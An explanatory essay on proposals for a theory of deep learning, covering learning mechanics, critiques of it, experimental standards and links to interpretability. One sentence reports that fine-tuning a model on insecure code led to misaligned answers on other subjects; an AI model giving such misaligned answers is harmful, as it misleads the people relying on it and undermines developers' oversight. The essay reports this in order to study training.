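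### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues call their proposed theory learning mechanics, because it treats training as the movement of a model through the space of its weights. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experimenters can measure everything that happens during training, so the only real obstacle is complexity.
2. Physicists have dealt with complex systems such as gases by describing averages instead of single particles.
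3. Five kinds of result show that a similar approach works for neural networks.
4. A mathematical theory of such averages is therefore likely to follow, with major progress in the next decade.

| Kind of result | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Settings simple enough to solve exactly | Deep linear networks | Harmonic oscillator |
| Limits in which the system gets simpler | Infinite width | Gas with infinitely many particles |
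| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Ohm's law |
| Hyperparameters with separable effects | Learning-rate transfer under μP | Reynolds number |
| Behaviour common to different systems | Similar representations | Critical phenomena |

The Reynolds number illustrates what proponents of an experimental science of deep learning hope for. It combines a pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity. Engineers can use it to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even though calculating the turbulent flow itself is extremely difficult.

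Some results already follow from the equations of training alone. In the two-weight network with loss (s − ab)²/2, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab) when the steps are very small, so a² − b² stays constant throughout training. Symmetries in realistic networks give similar conserved quantities, though SGD changes them slightly and predictably.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means any assumption about the weights must eventually follow from the training procedure. "Comprehensive" means one theory should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights. "Humble" means the theory should include a description of where it stops working. No existing result meets all seven criteria. Central flows predict the path of full-batch training closely but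 don't yet cover the way developers train language models, and μP is useful but covers only a few settings.

### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Much of this work assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a practical network roughly approximates an infinitely large one. Engineers calculate how a metal beam bends by dividing it into a mesh, and a finer mesh gives a more accurate answer. Similarly, increasing a network's width and depth would bring it closer to the infinite limit. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, Simon illustrated limits with the expression 5 + 1/x. If a property of a network equals 5 + 1/n at width n, it is 5.1 at width 10 but 5.0001 at width 10,000, so a theorist who can calculate only the 5 is nearly right about a large model.

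According to this hypothesis, finite size usually makes a network worse and is worth accepting only because it saves data, memory and computation. Simon and colleagues say a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could obtain that benefit in any other way.

Finite learning rates may not be a counterexample to the hypothesis. Full-batch training generalized better at higher rates in an experiment by Damian and colleagues, but central flows reproduce the effect of large steps on the path of training by adding a penalty on sharpness to infinitely small ones, so the benefit may well be available without large steps. A defender could probably answer most proposed counterexamples in a similar way. The hypothesis also doesn't specify which infinite network is meant. Infinite width can make training either lazy or rich, and infinite depth also has two versions. If the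 model grows without limit while the dataset stays fixed, it can fit the data perfectly, and the theory no longer describes how loss varies with model size. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise. A testable version would specify the limit and how quickly a particular measurement should approach it.

### Does the theory only explain what was already known?

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that the case for some theory of deep learning is stronger than the case for a broad or useful one. It mainly objects that theorists mostly explain known phenomena after the fact, and it accepts only μP as a partial exception. The reviewer also reports that deep learning engineers have not found this kind of academic theory useful for language models.

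Simon told Imbue nearly the opposite, that developers used μP widely around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5 and that it now shapes how people think about scaling up models. Neither claim comes with evidence an outsider could check. Some published training recipes use μP and others don't, which suggests that its actual use is somewhere in between.

Simon and colleagues reply that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning are already useful. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, some optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. Scaling laws are a weak example, because researchers found them by fitting curves.

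Explaining a known fact is worthwhile, as Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws was, but anyone who already knows the answer can adjust a theory until it fits. Simon and colleagues accept that calculating the exponents of scaling laws before measuring them would be a decisive test.

### Which algorithm did this model learn?

*Quick Paper Review* also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. On this view, learning mechanics would fall short of a scientific theory of deep learning even if it succeeded completely.

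The objection is right about the limits of the theory. The experiment with strings of parentheses showed that equally accurate networks can follow different rules. A theory of averages could at best predict what share of runs would learn each rule. A developer with one finished model would still have to test it or look inside it to find out which rule it follows.

Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a theory with this scope deserves their paper's title.

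### A theory of data

A reader who commented on *Quick Paper Review* argued instead that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about current language models, the complexity that matters is probably in the data. The commenter also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method can generalize well on completely arbitrary data, so networks that generalize must be exploiting some structure in real data.

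The reviewer replied that the theorems also show the need for a suitable learner, since a rock can't generalize no matter how much data it is given. Separately from the theorems, experiments with random labels had shown by 2016 that a theory of generalization must take account of what the network is asked to learn. The reviewer also doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful in practice. Simon and colleagues say both kinds of theory are necessary and count the study of data as part of learning mechanics.

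One candidate for the missing structure is compositional sparsity, which means that a complicated function is built from simple ones that each depend on only a few variables. Suppose a function has eight inputs, each with ten possible values. A table of all its outputs needs 100 million entries. But if the function combines the inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one is left, it consists of seven two-input functions. If each intermediate result also has ten possible values, seven tables with 100 entries each are enough.

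*A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) argues that compositional sparsity explains how deep networks can represent functions of many variables without becoming impossibly large. It acknowledges that researchers understand much less about how training finds such a representation. Giving a network hints about the structure often makes learning much easier, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find suitable structure just because it exists in the data.

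The scaling experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that the text and the training set-up both matter, because the exponents depended on both.

### Explaining behaviour instead of patching it

Biderman and colleagues argue that training should be the main object of study, because developers need to know how unwanted behaviour develops during training to predict or prevent it. They say developers usually correct the finished model instead, and that such fixes are brittle because they don't address the cause of the behaviour. Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged.

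Some researchers want AI theories to meet the standards of other sciences, especially successful prediction. Their example is Darwin, who in 1862 examined a Madagascan orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. AI researchers, by contrast, describe trained models in great detail but rarely predict what a model will do.

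Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of progress, each harder than the one before:

1. **Predict.** Forecast a property of the model before the run ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. **Intervene.** Notice that a run is heading towards a bad result and redirect it while it is still going.
3. **Design.** Choose the properties in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them.

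Advocates of an experimental science of deep learning treat the ability to predict results and find good training procedures as a sign of understanding, but people could do both without understanding why they work. A fitted curve can predict a result that nobody can explain, and someone could find a good training procedure by trying enough of them.

By these tests, the study of social bias is far behind the study of memorization. A developer might want an image model's pictures of each profession to match the real share of women in it. Training data with the right proportions is not enough to ensure this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. For example, if 60% of the training pictures for a profession show women and the model always draws the most typical case, every picture it makes of that profession will show a woman.

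### Is engineering enough?

Many people think that running large experiments, testing on benchmarks and fixing problems afterwards is enough as long as models keep improving. Biderman and colleagues accept that these methods work, but argue that without a predictive theory, developers can't anticipate failures, and success at one scale is a poor guide to the next.

The history of scaling laws supports part of this reply, since Kaplan and colleagues' rule misled developers about larger models. But Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule with better experiments, without needing a theory of why loss follows a power law, so the case supports careful experiments more than it supports theory.

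Kunin, who wrote the learning mechanics paper with Simon, told Imbue that trial and error is a particular problem in deep learning because engineers only influence the model that a training run produces, whereas bridge designers decide a bridge's shape directly. A design choice in training can have effects that nobody intended or thought to test for, as when fine-tuning on insecure code led to misaligned answers on other subjects.

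Biderman and colleagues also answer those who think networks are too complex, or training too random, for any theory. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics successfully describe random processes, and that even approximate theories can guide decisions. They reply to people who put immediate safety fixes first that better knowledge of training would add to those fixes without replacing them.

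A newer objection is that AI systems could do the research themselves, and that humans need not understand the results. Biderman and colleagues reply that this would produce better models faster but leave their failures just as hard to understand. Simon and colleagues argue that people need a theory they can follow to oversee AI systems, and that theory is already useful. *Quick Paper Review* calls this their weakest reply, because the reviewer doubts that current theory is useful.

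### Edge cases and broad theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar are more concerned with which experiments are worth doing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most deep learning research is supposed to be useful eventually.
2. Double descent, grokking and lottery tickets are edge cases that people building practical models rarely meet.
3. An explanation that covers only one of them is therefore of little value.
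4. Edge cases are still worth studying when they test or improve a broad theory.

They invented an absurd explanation to show how easy it is to find a narrow one. They took examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' weights and counted the prime numbers among them. In both cases, the count closely tracked test performance. One could explain this with a story about hidden arithmetic in the training data, but nobody would expect that story to help with another network, and a theory has to predict something beyond the results it was built to explain.

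A complete explanation can also be useless. Anyone with a network's weights can calculate every activation and update exactly without learning any general principle that applies elsewhere.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections. The first is that some people do research purely out of curiosity. Jeffares and van der Schaar don't want to discourage this, but they say most people in this field want their work to be useful. The second is that researchers already know all this. They reply that many papers still explain a single phenomenon without connecting it to anything broader. The third and most serious is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. They reply that such judgements are unreliable but still better than chance.

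Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument depends on current practice. If developers ran short of text and had to train large models many times over on a small supply, the double descent peak could become a practical problem. It is also hard to judge early whether research on a phenomenon will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves credit research on grokking with drawing attention to a numerical problem in the softmax function and leading to a more stable alternative, which would have been hard to foresee from experiments on small tables of modular arithmetic.

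### What good experiments need

Both supporters and critics of an experimental science of deep learning want better experiments. Rahimi criticized the field's methods in a talk, then asked for simple experiments and simple theorems in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He thought more mathematics for its own sake would not help.

A researcher who runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend preregistration, which means writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before running the experiment. They also want researchers to report negative results. Ootani's grokking experiments show the benefit, because readers can see that a prediction about weight decay failed.

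**Many seeds.** When runs split into groups that follow different rules, an average over seeds may describe none of them.

A new method can appear better than an old one just because it was tuned more. Suppose a model's score varies between settings with a standard deviation of about one point. If a researcher tries ten settings for the new method and one for the old, the new method's best score will on average be about 1.5 points higher, even if the two methods are equally good. Image researchers long debated whether transformers were better than convolutional networks. According to Simon and colleagues, the two perform about equally well with the same computation, amount of data and training recipe.

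Unless a model's developers release its training checkpoints and data, nobody else can check when a behaviour developed or which examples the model had seen by then.

A result from one small model may depend on the model's size, which is a reason to test it at more than one scale. It may also depend on other features of the model, such as the language it was trained on. Biderman and colleagues point out that most research on "language models" uses models trained mainly on English, and that the same kind of model learns some languages more easily than others.

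### A success and a failure

The research on whether Pythia models better memorize data they see later in training comes closest to meeting these standards. The original researchers stated their expectation beforehand and reported a null result. Lesci and colleagues were able to overturn that result at several model sizes because the models, checkpoints and data were public.

Improving the method after a null result is risky, because researchers who keep changing the analysis will often find the effect they expected even if it isn't real. The risk is smaller here because Kuditipudi and colleagues confirmed the effect with a different method and in a second family of models.

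Research on selective neurons shows that confirming a regularity is not enough to establish what it explains. These neurons respond mainly to one class of input, such as pictures of dogs, and researchers hoped to use them to explain how networks work. As Biderman and colleagues recount, Leavitt and Morcos reported in 2021 that such neurons harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues explained in 2023 that this is because the neurons are left over from an early stage of training. Training more networks with different random seeds might only have confirmed that selective neurons exist. Researchers had to test the neurons' effect on performance and follow them through training to discover that they were a poor guide to how a network works.

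### Comparison with interpretability

Most research in mechanistic interpretability examines a finished model and tries to identify the features and circuits behind its behaviour. It can therefore address which algorithm a particular model uses, a question that learning mechanics leaves open. *Quick Paper Review* also argues that it is more productive than learning mechanics. The reviewer says that at least one leading developer uses a type of sparse autoencoder in production, and that this technique came from toy models of superposition.

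Experimental results are also easy to over-interpret. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem most important, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, so the patterns must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the input data or the researchers' expectations. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is a simple check that serves the same purpose as a tuned baseline in other experiments.

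Simon and colleagues think a theory of training could test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make:

- A feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations.
- Features and circuits are confined to particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- Complicated computations are combinations of simpler ones.

If theorists could derive when training makes these assumptions true, interpretability researchers would know where their methods should work. Interpretability can also help theorists by giving them specific things to explain. For example, theorists began to study how induction heads form after interpretability researchers found them in trained models.
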